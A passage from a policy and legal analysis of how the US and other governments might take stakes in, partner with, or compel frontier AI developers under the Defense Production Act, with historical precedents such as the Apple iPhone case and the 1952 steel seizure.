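Under Sam Altman's idea, leading AI developers would each give the government 5% of their shares. This goes further than the Intel deal because the government would pay nothing. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). The shares would go into a fund resembling the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays the state's residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own about 50%, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026).

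President Trump said he would soon meet various AI companies, according to Asianet Newsable. But OpenAI's talks about giving the government a stake were still very preliminary in early July, Axios reported, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress because the CHIPS Act would not cover it. A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not begun such talks.

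OpenAI's owners could still gain from giving away 5% of the company. They would break even if the gift raised the company's value by about $45 billion, or 5.3%, since their remaining 95% would then be worth as much as the whole company was before. Better relations with Washington might be worth that much. News of the offer came days after the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked more like a political move to win favour than a way of sharing benefits.

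A regulator should be wary of accepting such a stake for the same reason. If a safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by $100 billion, a fund holding 5% would lose $5 billion. Officials might accept that loss, but households that received a dividend from the fund would also have a reason to oppose the rule. If the government took equal shares from all the leading developers, it would have no financial reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic, but it would still have a reason to prefer both to a start-up in which it owned nothing.

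Axios describes taxing AI companies' income or the output of their models as an alternative to a government stake. A tax treats competitors alike, and the government already collects one on corporate profits. One advantage of a stake over a profits tax is that shares can gain value for years before a fast-growing company reports a taxable profit. However, neither a tax nor a stake brings a developer into a national programme. OpenAI could pay the tax or give the government shares without owing it any research, and the company could not take the shares back if the relationship soured.

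### South Korea's failed tenders

In early 2025, South Korea's government invited companies to help build and run a national AI computing centre costing more than 2 trillion won (roughly $1.5 billion). A new company would own the centre, with the public sector holding 51% of the shares and private investors 49%. The government could require the private investors to buy back its shares. It also wanted Korean-designed chips to make up half of the centre's AI chips by 2030.

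The government received no bids by the first deadline, 30 May, and none by 13 June after it tried again on the same terms. Investors would have put up almost half the money without controlling the company, and the buy-back clause could have left them bearing the whole loss if the centre did badly. The chip requirement would also have forced them to rely on products that few customers had asked for.

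In September the government cut the public share to below 30%, dropped the buy-back clause and removed the quota for Korean chips. By the October deadline it had a bid from a consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's technology services company. The consortium also included Naver and Kakao, two of the country's largest internet companies, and planned to have at least 15,000 advanced chips running by 2028.

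This is better evidence than most of the American cases because the terms changed while the companies, the country and the basic project stayed much the same. It supports the participation condition, because the companies were free to refuse and did so until the deal improved. It does not show which of the three changes mattered most. South Korea had also elected a new president, Lee Jae-myung, in June, and his promise of heavy public spending on AI may have made the centre's future look safer. The government still had only one bidder, so it had little bargaining power over the remaining terms.

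The Korean case also qualifies the idea that profit wins companies over. The original terms let investors profit but did not give them control over the business or protect them from losses. The US government had given American manufacturers that protection in 1940 by owning the factories itself.

### Europe and India

The European Union plans up to five "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for them. Companies and investors would build the centres. The EU and national governments would cover roughly a third of the construction cost in return for a share of the computing time, and the companies could sell the rest.

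When the Commission asked who was interested, it received 76 responses covering 60 sites in 16 countries. This figure is not comparable with the number of bidders in South Korea, because a bidder there would have had to invest, while a response to the Commission did not commit anyone to spending money. The Commission will learn how willing the companies are to invest when they must sign contracts.

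Under India's national programme, private companies keep full ownership of their chips, and the government pays up to 40% of the bill for approved start-ups and researchers who use them. By late 2025 the programme had arranged access to about 38,000 chips. The government also chose a start-up, Sarvam, to build an Indian language model and gave it the use of 4,096 Nvidia chips, a subsidy worth about $11 million. Companies can join easily because they can find other customers for their chips when their commitment ends, but the government will own neither the machines nor the expertise when it stops paying.

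### Belfield's allied project

Under the existing American partnerships, each developer trains its own models. Belfield proposes a far larger, five-phase plan in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would eventually carry out most frontier training together.

In the first, the United States would agree on a pilot project with countries such as Britain, Canada, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Other customers would already have ordered the best available chips, so the partners would promise to buy the next generation before it existed, an arrangement called an advance market commitment. Chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers would do the work, probably under one lead contractor. The US government would find land and electricity, speed up permits, and protect the site from spies.

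The partners would then build a computing cluster in the United States and train one frontier model, testing it for dangers throughout. Member countries could use the model over a network, or licensed organisations in each country could receive a copy of its weights under supervision.

If the pilot went well, the third phase would repeat the process with each new generation of chips, every one or two years. The members could decide each time whether to spend more, so none of them would have to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at the start. This would avoid repeating the F-35 programme's early commitment to production.

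The fourth phase would bring in the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the joint project for a set period, but governments would not ban other companies from training frontier models. The project would later pass the chips on to licensed organisations and buy newer ones. Developers outside the project could still build smaller models or adapt the project's models.

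The last phase would concern rivals, above all China. Belfield thinks letting them join would carry too great a risk of theft, but they could receive information about training runs and perhaps inspect the site, as countries do under arms control treaties.

Belfield ranks this design against a project run by private companies and one run by a single government. The table gives the order for each quality.

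| Quality | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Allied | National | Private |
| Secure from theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Non-adversarial | Allied | Private | National |
| Peaceful | Allied | Private | National |
| Hard to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven qualities, but the ranks are Belfield's own judgements and do not show how large the differences are. Several of the qualities also overlap. For example, an allied project ranks well as both non-adversarial and peaceful largely because other countries would find it less threatening. Its last place on feasibility may outweigh its other ranks, because its other qualities matter only if it is built.

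The ranking also conflicts with the proposed way of making decisions. Belfield expects an allied project to be safer and harder to misuse partly because it would include several decision-makers. But Belfield thinks voting and consensus are both unlikely, because the United States would not risk gridlock or being outvoted. Instead, the United States would decide after notifying or consulting the others. Allies and companies could object or withdraw.

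Their influence therefore depends on how credible that threat is. Some allies have a lot to withhold. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, which manufactures the chips themselves. Belfield suggests that excluded allies might even start a rival project, but doubts they would, because the East Asian ones rely on the United States for defence. An ally in that position could complain about a reckless decision but probably could not stop it.

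Companies would have more freedom at first. A developer that disliked the pilot could return to training its own models and lose only the deal. By the fourth phase, however, a developer that left might be unable to buy the chips it needed to stay at the frontier. One that stayed would then be participating under threat, even if it had joined willingly and was still formally a partner. Belfield acknowledges that this phase would concentrate power and calls for oversight by Congress and the courts, but oversight would not restore the company's ability to refuse, which was the main reason for choosing partnership.

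The design also lacks a formula for dividing the profits, although Belfield expects companies to demand clear rules on access and benefits. Protecting the project against foreign governments may require intrusive background checks, travel restrictions, and work in cramped, windowless rooms without personal devices. Belfield accepts that these measures would probably hurt recruitment and slow research.

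The plan depends on AI progress continuing to require ever more computing power. If better algorithms let a company train a frontier model with far fewer chips, governments would have less need to pool their money, and controlling the chip supply would not bring the remaining developers into the project. Belfield says this would make the case for the project much weaker.

### Control in small steps

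Belfield's project would need a treaty-like agreement and a great deal of money. "Soft nationalisation" is a forecast that the US government will get much of the same control without either. Its proponents do not recommend this outcome, but they expect officials to respond to each new security worry with another rule, contract or appointment, until it becomes hard to say where regulation ends and nationalisation begins.

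Like Belfield, they doubt that the government will take over the developers outright, partly because doing so would be expensive. Some developers' AI work, such as Google's, is also too closely tied to the rest of the business to separate cleanly, and American politicians tend to believe that competition produces better technology. Above all, they expect milder measures to give the government most of what it wants. The table shows how control could grow in four areas.

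| Area | Mild | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint work | Single contracts | A partnership to build government models | Merging AI teams into a federal agency |
| Management | Official advisers | Government seats on the board | Officials choose the executives |
| Training | Reporting large training runs | Approval before each run | A ban above a certain size |
| Customers | Reporting who they are | Approval of important sales | The government as sole distributor |

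Events since 2025 fit the milder half of this table fairly well, and none of them required buying a company. Developers have signed single contracts with the Pentagon and the Energy Department, and they are expected to give the government early access to new models. According to Axios, the White House was still deciding in July 2026 when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely.

The forecast is hard to test, though, because almost anything the government does could count as a step towards control. A reporting rule may remain a reporting rule for decades. American banks and drug companies have operated under close supervision for generations without becoming state property. The forecast would be more convincing if it specified which measures lead to stronger ones, and how quickly.

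It also treats control mainly as something officials impose, but companies sometimes invite it. OpenAI offered shares, and developers competed for the Pentagon's money. A company may welcome a rule that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, or accept supervision in exchange for electricity and faster permits. Such a company is still a willing partner, though the government gains influence over it.

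Small concessions can still weaken that willingness. A developer might accept an adviser to keep a contract, then a board member to get a permit, then prior approval of its training runs because its competitors had already agreed to it. Each step may do the company less harm than a quarrel with the government would, so it may never see a good time to refuse. After several years, it could have lost control of its most important decisions without ever receiving an order.

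## What can the US government legally force an AI company to do?

How freely a developer agrees to each concession depends on what the government could order if the developer refused. In the United States, the power to issue such orders comes mainly from the Defense Production Act (DPA). Congress wrote it with steel mills and tank factories in mind, and no court has yet decided how it applies to an AI model.

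The president can use the Act only for national defence, but the Act defines that term broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service, it covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, the protection of critical infrastructure, and directly related activities. A military or intelligence programme fits this definition easily. A science programme would fit if it concerned energy or nuclear weapons, but the government would find it harder to justify making a developer help with cancer research.

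### Priority orders

The Act's powers to compel work come from a single sentence in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*. It lets the president put defence contracts first and require "any person he finds to be capable" of the work to accept them.

The Pentagon routinely places priority orders, roughly 300,000 a year, and most suppliers notice only a rating printed on the purchase order. A supplier passes the rating on when it buys what it needs to fill the order, so an AI developer with a rated order could require its cloud company to provide computing power ahead of other customers.

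In one of the best-known orders of recent years, President Trump told his health secretary on 27 March 2020 to make General Motors accept and prioritise contracts for ventilators, which hospitals feared running out of for COVID-19 patients. He complained that GM was wasting time in negotiations. GM had already agreed to work with Ventec, a small ventilator maker, and was preparing a factory in Indiana. On 8 April the health department announced a $489 million contract for 30,000 ventilators, or about $16,300 each. The two companies finished them by the start of September.

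The order mainly cut short the bargaining and put GM ahead of other buyers of the same parts. GM did not contest it, so it is weak evidence of what the government can force an unwilling company to do. It does show that the government was willing to use the Act for a product outside a company's usual business, since GM had never made ventilators.

### Allocation

The president can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defence, on whatever conditions he chooses. During the Korean War, officials used this power to divide metals such as aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. An allocation order today could require a cloud company to reserve 20,000 chips for a national AI programme.

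Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analyses how these powers apply to AI in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He relies partly on James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court. Baker found that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so judges have had few chances to interpret the provision's sweeping language. In April 2020, however, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used it to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country.

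The Commerce Department's regulations allow allocation orders only when priority orders would not meet defence needs or would badly disrupt the economy for a long time. Within that limit, a company must "accept and comply with every allocation order received", according to the eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*.

Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise get enough of it without causing hardship in that market. The statute's wording requires this finding only for such controls, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as a condition for all these powers. The president would not need the finding to order one developer to serve the Pentagon first, but probably would need it to decide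 which companies could buy advanced chips, and so who could train a frontier model.

### Information

President Biden used a milder power in his 2023 executive order on AI. The order told the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans, their safety test results, who held the model weights, and how they protected the weights. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

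Rozenshtein notes that Republicans had called even these reports overreach. But the 2023 order makes it harder for a developer to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all. The government can use the information power to learn what a company has, which would help it decide what to order, but not to make the company build or sell anything.

A person who withholds the information faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The government must keep most of what it collects confidential.

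### When a supplier may refuse

According to FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, a supplier must normally accept every rated order and cannot charge more or impose worse terms than it would for a comparable ordinary order. If it cannot deliver by the requested date, it must refuse that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It also cannot let a new rated order interfere with those it has already accepted, unless the new one has a higher rating.

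Section 700.13 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), sets the rules for refusing these orders. The table lists the grounds on which a supplier may choose to refuse, with examples of how each might apply to AI.

| Ground for refusal | Possible example |
|---|---|
| The buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment | An agency rejects a usage policy that other customers accept |
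| The supplier does not sell the item or perform the service | An agency orders a kind of model that the developer has never offered |
| The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | An agency orders a model that the developer uses only for internal research |
| The buyer, if it is not the US government, makes the item or performs the service itself | A defence contractor with its own model orders a rival's |
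| Filling the order would break another Commerce Department rule or order under the DPA or related laws | Commerce has already reserved the same chips for another project |

The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject an ordinary rated order, and 10 for one with the higher rating. It must give reasons for any rejection.

These protections are weaker than they look, because they apply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. The president could have the department remove them in a particular case. A company that still wanted to refuse would have to argue that the order exceeded the Act or violated the Constitution.

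A person who wilfully disobeys a valid order commits a crime and can be fined up to $10,000 under the Act, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The fine would be negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the threat of prison would matter to its executives. The government can also ask a judge to order compliance, and a company that defied the judge would risk much larger penalties for contempt of court.

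### Taking property

The Defense Production Act's requisition power would have been the simplest way for the government to obtain a data centre, but it lapsed in 1953. The Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure ruling had already made it risky for a president to take over private factories without authority from Congress.

The Selective Service Act of 1948, mainly a conscription law, still lets the president order goods that Congress has authorised for the armed forces. If a company refuses, the president can take possession of its plant and operate it. The power covers "articles or materials", so it suits ammunition better than access to an AI model over a network, though it might help the government obtain chips from a manufacturer.

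### Faster access to an existing model

Rozenshtein considers it well established that the government can, in a crisis, require a developer to answer an agency's requests before anyone else's when the agency already buys access to the model. The agency would be buying an existing service, and officials already use rated orders for software.

The developer's other customers would wait longer, but the DPA protects companies from damages claims over what they do to comply with an order, so a bank whose software slowed down could not win damages from the developer. The developer could object that it had too few chips to serve the agency by the requested date, but it would have to offer a later one.

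Being served before other customers does not change what the agency is allowed to do with the model. If the developer's regular terms prohibit mass surveillance, that prohibition still applies to the agency.

### The same model without usage restrictions

The agency might instead want the model without the contract terms that limit its use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was probably demanding this when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic in February 2026. Rozenshtein argues that the legality of such a demand under the DPA depends on whether a model without those terms is an existing product or a new one.

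The government could argue that the model's weights and abilities stay the same and only the contract terms change. It could place a priority order and have Commerce override the developer's right to insist on its regular terms. It could also use allocation, since the president can allocate services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. He would then set the permitted uses as one of those conditions.

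The developer could reply that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it offers nobody a version without them. Baker notes that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security think companies must accept contracts even for things they do not normally supply, but believes Congress should have said so clearly if it meant this. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who has studied the DPA and AI, thinks neither side's case is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power may favour the government.

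The developer's argument would be much weaker if it already sold the model to someone else on looser terms, because it could not claim that no looser version existed. The argument would be stronger if the restrictions were built into the service, as with the separate filters many developers run to block dangerous requests before the model answers. Switching off a filter takes engineering work and changes what the customer receives, though far less than retraining the model would.

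The developer could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress before accepting that an unclear law gives the executive branch a vast power. As Rozenshtein points out, the Supreme Court had just used the doctrine against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. But Congress plainly meant the DPA to let presidents direct parts of the economy, so a challenge to it is less promising than one to the tariff law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh also observed in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security. A developer would have a better chance using the doctrine to dispute one unusual demand than to attack the Act's use for AI as a whole.

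The government might get a company to comply without ever winning this argument in court. Baker writes that "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" in some negotiations. A developer that thought it had an even chance of winning might still give in, since losing could hurt it far more than giving up the terms it was defending.

### A retrained model

Some of a model's refusals come from its training, so they remain when the contract changes. To remove them, the developer would have to train the model further, test it and correct anything the training damaged. Rozenshtein thinks the resulting model looks much more like a new product, which makes an order to produce it harder to defend.

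The government could argue from the text of the DPA that retraining is a service, because the Act defines services to include the development of a critical technology item. It could also cite the ventilators, where a company accepted an order for something it had never made. Some developers have weakened their own position by making special models for government. In 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for national security customers that refuse less often when they handle classified material. A company that adapts models for one agency cannot easily say that it does not offer that service, though it could still say that it never removes particular safeguards.

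Forced retraining also raises a free speech question. If a developer's decisions about how its model should answer are editorial choices, like a newspaper's, an order to change them may force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that a social media company can express itself by choosing and arranging other people's posts. Several justices questioned how far this principle extends, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether it would still hold if a company left the judgement to an AI tool.

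The government could argue that it was buying a tool for its own use. If only military analysts saw the model's output, nobody would mistake it for the company's opinions. That argument seems good when an agency wants a model to analyse satellite images. It is weaker if the order dictates what the model must tell the public about politics.

### Apple and the locked iPhone

Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI is the closest American case to the government forcing an AI company to retrain a model, because the government wanted Apple to write software that weakened its own product.

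In December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone, and the county, which owned it, consented to a search. But the phone was locked. It might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it made users wait longer and longer between guesses. Without these protections, a computer could have found the four-digit passcode within an hour, because there are only 10,000 possibilities.

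On 16 February 2016, before Apple had presented its side, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered the company to write software that disabled the automatic erasure, removed the delays and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. The FBI could not do this itself because iPhones accept only system software that carries Apple's digital signature. The order required the software to work only on this phone and allowed Apple to keep it on its own premises.

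Pym relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to do their work. In *United States v. New York Telephone* in 1977, the Supreme Court had approved an order under the Act that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers suspects dialled.

Apple asked Pym to cancel the order. It argued that Congress had considered how far technology companies must help investigators and had never imposed a duty like this one. It also argued that it would have to create new software, whereas the telephone company had only provided spare lines and ordinary technical help. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and it expected many more requests once it had complied with one. It warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal or demand the software. Apple also claimed that computer code is a form of speech,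 so the order forced it to speak against its beliefs. It added that conscripting a company like this denied it due process.

The Justice Department replied that it had lawful permission to search one phone, that only Apple could help, and that a few weeks of work was a small burden for such a rich company. It accused Apple of putting its marketing ahead of a terrorism investigation.

On 29 February, in a Brooklyn drug case, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused to make Apple unlock another iPhone, though his ruling did not bind Pym. The government was asking for less in this case, because the phone ran older software and Apple could extract its data without writing new software. Apple had done so for investigators in dozens of earlier cases. Orenstein still concluded, in words Rozenshtein quotes, that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

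Pym never ruled on Apple's objections. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later it had the data and dropped the case. In April it also dropped its appeal in Brooklyn, after someone gave investigators the passcode. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI's phone specialists had been slow to ask outside companies for help, and that one of those companies had nearly finished its method before the court case began.

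Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a better case against an AI developer than it had against Apple, because the All Writs Act only fills gaps in other laws, while the DPA expressly gives the president power to compel. Orenstein's main reason is therefore less applicable here. A developer could more plausibly repeat Apple's objection to making a new product, since Baker finds no clear duty in the DPA to do so. But it might find it harder than Apple to show that complying would be a heavy burden, because a small team can often change a model's refusals quickly. Judges might still hesitate to make a company build something so opposed to its own product.

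### Handing over the weights

A government that had a model's weights could remove the model's refusals itself. Researchers have done this to smaller, openly published models for a few hundred dollars. The government could also run the model on classified networks without the developer's involvement, and keep using it if the developer later withdrew its service.

The Defense Production Act does not mention model weights. Its definition of materials includes products and some technical information, so the government could argue that weights are a product the president can allocate. The 2023 order would do little to support that argument, because it required companies to report who held the weights and how they were protected, but did not require them to hand over a copy.

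A developer that sells access only over a network could say that its weights are for its own use and that it has never filled an order for them. It could also argue that being made to hand them over amounts to requisition. Allocation lets officials decide who uses a company's output and who gets it first, while a permanent copy of the weights would let the government produce that output itself. In 1950 Congress gave presidents a separate power to take property, which it let expire three years later. This suggests that Congress did not think the allocation power already let them take property.

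This argument is fairly strong, but it does not protect every developer equally. Some developers publish their models' weights, so an agency can download them like anyone else. Others let cloud companies run copies of their models in secure government data centres. An agency might order a cloud company to keep a copy running after the developer objected, and the cloud company would have less reason than the developer to fight for the developer's trade secrets. A temporary order to keep a copy running would also resemble allocation more closely than a demand for a permanent copy would.

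If a court allowed the handover, the developer would probably be entitled to compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. The payment could be very large, but the company could not recover its secret once the government had copied it.

### Why the staff can still leave

An order under the DPA applies to the company, but the people who would do the work can still resign. The U.S. Code excludes "contracts of employment" from the priority power, so the president cannot use it to order a researcher to work for a developer or to put a government job before another one. The Thirteenth Amendment also bans involuntary servitude, and American courts do not force people to carry out employment contracts. At most, they can award damages or stop someone from revealing secrets.

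Congress can conscript people into the armed forces, but that would make them soldiers, with military pay and discipline. It has been much less willing to conscript civilian workers. President Roosevelt asked for a national service law in January 1944, when the country was short of labour for its war factories. The House passed a version in 1945, but the Senate rejected the final bill that April. The case for conscripting workers into a peacetime AI programme would be far weaker.

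During the iPhone dispute, The New York Times reported that some Apple engineers might refuse to write the software or resign. If enough had resigned, Apple could truthfully have told the judge that it could no longer do the work. The same could happen under the DPA, because the president can require a contract only from someone capable of performing it, and only a wilful failure is a crime. Executives could not prevent such resignations, but it would be risky for them to arrange any.

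### How long the powers last

After the DPA lapsed in late 2025, Congress restored its main powers until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and then until 30 September. Section 2004 of September's stopgap spending act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), keeps them in force until 11 December. The act passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

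President Trump's use of the DPA for oil in October therefore fell within the extension, but it does not set a precedent for forcing a company to work. According to the Department of Energy, the related refinery programme offers companies up to $150 million under Title III.

Four sections of the Act do not expire. Section 708 covers agreements between competitors, another section protects companies from liability for obeying orders, and a third lets the government review foreign investments. The fourth, section 104, prevents the president from using the Act to control wages or prices without approval from Congress. It also stops officials from making anyone help with chemical or biological warfare unless the president, or a cabinet-level official he has chosen, authorises it. Congress has not created a similar exception for autonomous weapons or surveillance.

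Companies would still have some obligations if the DPA lapsed. The Act preserves contracts made before it expires, and the Selective Service Act's powers over industry have no expiry date. When the DPA lapsed before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush used the Selective Service Act and another older law to keep priority orders in force. A developer still disputing a new order would benefit more from a lapse than one that had already accepted a contract.

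The House is considering a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which would extend the powers to September 2031. But it would let the president use priority orders and allocation only to deal with a formally declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could restrict use of the powers. The limit would stop an agency from issuing routine orders to an AI developer based on a president's general view of defence needs. But presidents can declare national emergencies themselves, and dozens are already in force, so a determined president could probably meet the new condition.

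The bill would also raise the fine for withholding information to $100,000 and set up a committee to study technologies such as AI. It would bar the government from using the DPA to acquire 15% or more of a company. The MP Materials deal would have reached that limit if the Pentagon had exercised its warrant in full.

The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 on 4 March, according to FastDemocracy's *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Before that vote, Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to stop agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to let them use high-risk technology in ways that could harm Americans. The committee rejected it 16–25, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). The committee's chairman, French Hill, said that the DPA "should be trying to manage scarcity" and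 that he did not want to undercut government authority.

Hill's view of the Act could help a developer that objected to an order. Limited computing power makes fast access to a model scarce, so a priority order deals with the problem he described. Removing usage restrictions would not give the government any more computing power. But one chairman's remark about a bill in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1950. The bill also would not clarify whether the president can order a developer to remove its restrictions, retrain a model or surrender the weights. The Senate had no matching bill by mid-August.

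## Can an unwilling company delay a programme in court?

A developer that disputes an order under the Defense Production Act can sue, but suing does not suspend the order. The company must obey or risk the penalties until a judge blocks it. How long the company can delay a programme therefore depends on how quickly a judge acts and whether the ruling survives an appeal.

### How a lawsuit stops the government

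Suppose the Commerce Department gives a developer ten days to supply the Pentagon with a version of its model that lacks the usual restrictions. To sue, the developer first needs standing. It must show that the government has harmed it or is about to, and that a court could remedy the harm. A company that has received an order can show this easily, but one that only expects an order may have to wait until it receives one.

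The developer can then ask for a temporary restraining order, which a federal judge can grant within hours. If the judge grants it before hearing from the government, it lasts for up to 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once. That would take the developer past the ten-day deadline.

To stop the order for longer, the developer needs a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. The judge weighs four factors, and each side would have arguments on all of them.

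| What the judge asks | The developer's argument | The government's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Will the company probably win? | The Act does not cover a product the company has never offered | The Act lets the president allocate services on his own conditions |
| Would it suffer harm that money could not repair? | A safeguard is worthless once the agency has used the model without it | The company would lose only money, and could sue for it |
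| Which side would suffer more? | A few weeks' delay would cost the agency little | Troops need the model now |
| What is in the public interest? | Officials should obey the law | Judges should not second-guess defence needs |

Judges take military claims very seriously. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a lower court had tried to protect whales by restricting the Navy's sonar training. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions that the Navy had challenged, holding that the Navy's need to train outweighed any harm to the whales, even irreparable harm. A developer with a good legal argument could also lose if a court decided that the military's need outweighed the harm to the company.

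The government can appeal against a preliminary injunction immediately and ask for a stay, which suspends the injunction during the appeal. The higher court applies a similar test, but now the government has to show that it will probably win and would suffer irreparable harm without a stay. In 2025 the Supreme Court repeatedly let the Trump administration carry out disputed policies while lawsuits against them continued. That year the Court also ruled that an injunction should normally protect only the parties who sued, so one developer's victory would not release its competitors from similar orders.

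### What prevents a delay

A clear statute helps the government most. In April 1944 President Roosevelt ordered the Army to seize Ken-Rad, a Kentucky radio-tube maker with about 5,000 workers, because a labour dispute threatened production. Ken-Rad had refused to pay wages set by the National War Labor Board, a federal agency that settled wartime labour disputes. The company asked a court to remove the Army, arguing that the Board had denied it a hearing and set ruinous wage rates.

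The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky ruled for the government in *Ken-Rad Tube & Lamp Corp., Owensboro, Ky. v. Badeau* (1944) on 9 May, 26 days after the seizure order. The court said it did not matter whether the Board's wage order was valid. Congress had authorised the president to seize war plants threatened by strikes, so Ken-Rad had to prove that he had acted arbitrarily, which it could not do. The Army stayed in the factory throughout the case.

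An owner with a right to payment may also be unable to get an injunction against a lawful taking, as the Supreme Court confirmed in its 1984 *Monsanto* decision on trade secrets. The owner normally sues for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly awards money and can rarely order officials to do anything.

Patent owners have even less power to stop the government. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, the government can use a patented invention without a licence, and the owner can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation". The same rule protects a contractor that uses the invention for the government with its authorisation or consent. Congress passed the first version in 1910, but it did not protect contractors, which is one reason aircraft manufacturers still worried about the Wright patent in 1917. After the Supreme Court allowed a patent suit against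 a Navy shipbuilder in 1918, Franklin D. Roosevelt, then acting Navy secretary, asked Congress to protect contractors, and it did that summer.

The law also gives officials bargaining power. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US health secretary threatened to buy generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut the drug's price by almost half.

A developer that had patented a training method therefore could not stop the Pentagon from using it, or from hiring a competitor to use it. Section 1498 has a similar rule for copyright, which could cover a developer's code. It does not mention trade secrets, the main legal protection for model weights. Since *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), companies have been able to ask a court to stop officials from releasing confidential business information without legal authority. A developer would have a better chance of an injunction if officials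 tried to share its weights with a competitor than if they used its patents, unless a statute authorised the sharing.

### The steel seizure of 1952

The steel companies won the most famous American case of this kind. In late 1951, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union wanted higher pay, and the companies refused to grant it unless the government let them charge more for steel. A federal board recommended a pay rise in March 1952, but price officials offered a smaller increase in steel prices than the companies demanded, according to the Truman Library. The union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

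President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills a few hours before the strike was due to begin. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the government. The workers stayed at work, and the companies sued.

Truman had several lawful alternatives. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let him ask a court to postpone a strike for up to 80 days. The Defense Production Act still let the government requisition property, but its lawyers called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Truman relied instead on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief. FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* contains the Supreme Court's account of what followed.

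After a judge refused them an emergency order on 9 April, the companies asked for a preliminary injunction. The government argued that they did not need one because they could recover any losses in the Court of Claims, which then handled claims for money against the government. Judge David Pine rejected this and every other government argument, and issued the injunction on 30 April. An appeals court suspended it the same day.

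Steelworkers began to walk out once Pine had ruled, so even this brief victory for the companies disrupted production. Truman sent telegrams to company presidents asking them to restore full operation as quickly as possible (Truman, 1952). The Supreme Court accepted the case on 3 May, heard it on 12 May, and ruled against Truman by six votes to three on 2 June. The dispute had lasted 55 days, and the government had held the mills for nearly all of them.

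Justice Hugo Black, who had also written the Bethlehem Steel decision, held that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. He wrote that taking property to prevent strikes was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". Black also doubted that the companies could recover money for an unlawful seizure, which weakened the government's case against an injunction.

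Justice Felix Frankfurter thought the public's need for steel should not have prevented an injunction, because a president who claims a disputed power will nearly always cite some great public need. If that were enough, courts could never examine the claim. Congress had also decided in 1947 not to let presidents seize factories to prevent strikes, and Frankfurter thought a judge should not reverse that choice when balancing the two sides' interests.

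Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence on later cases than Black's. It divides presidential acts into three categories:

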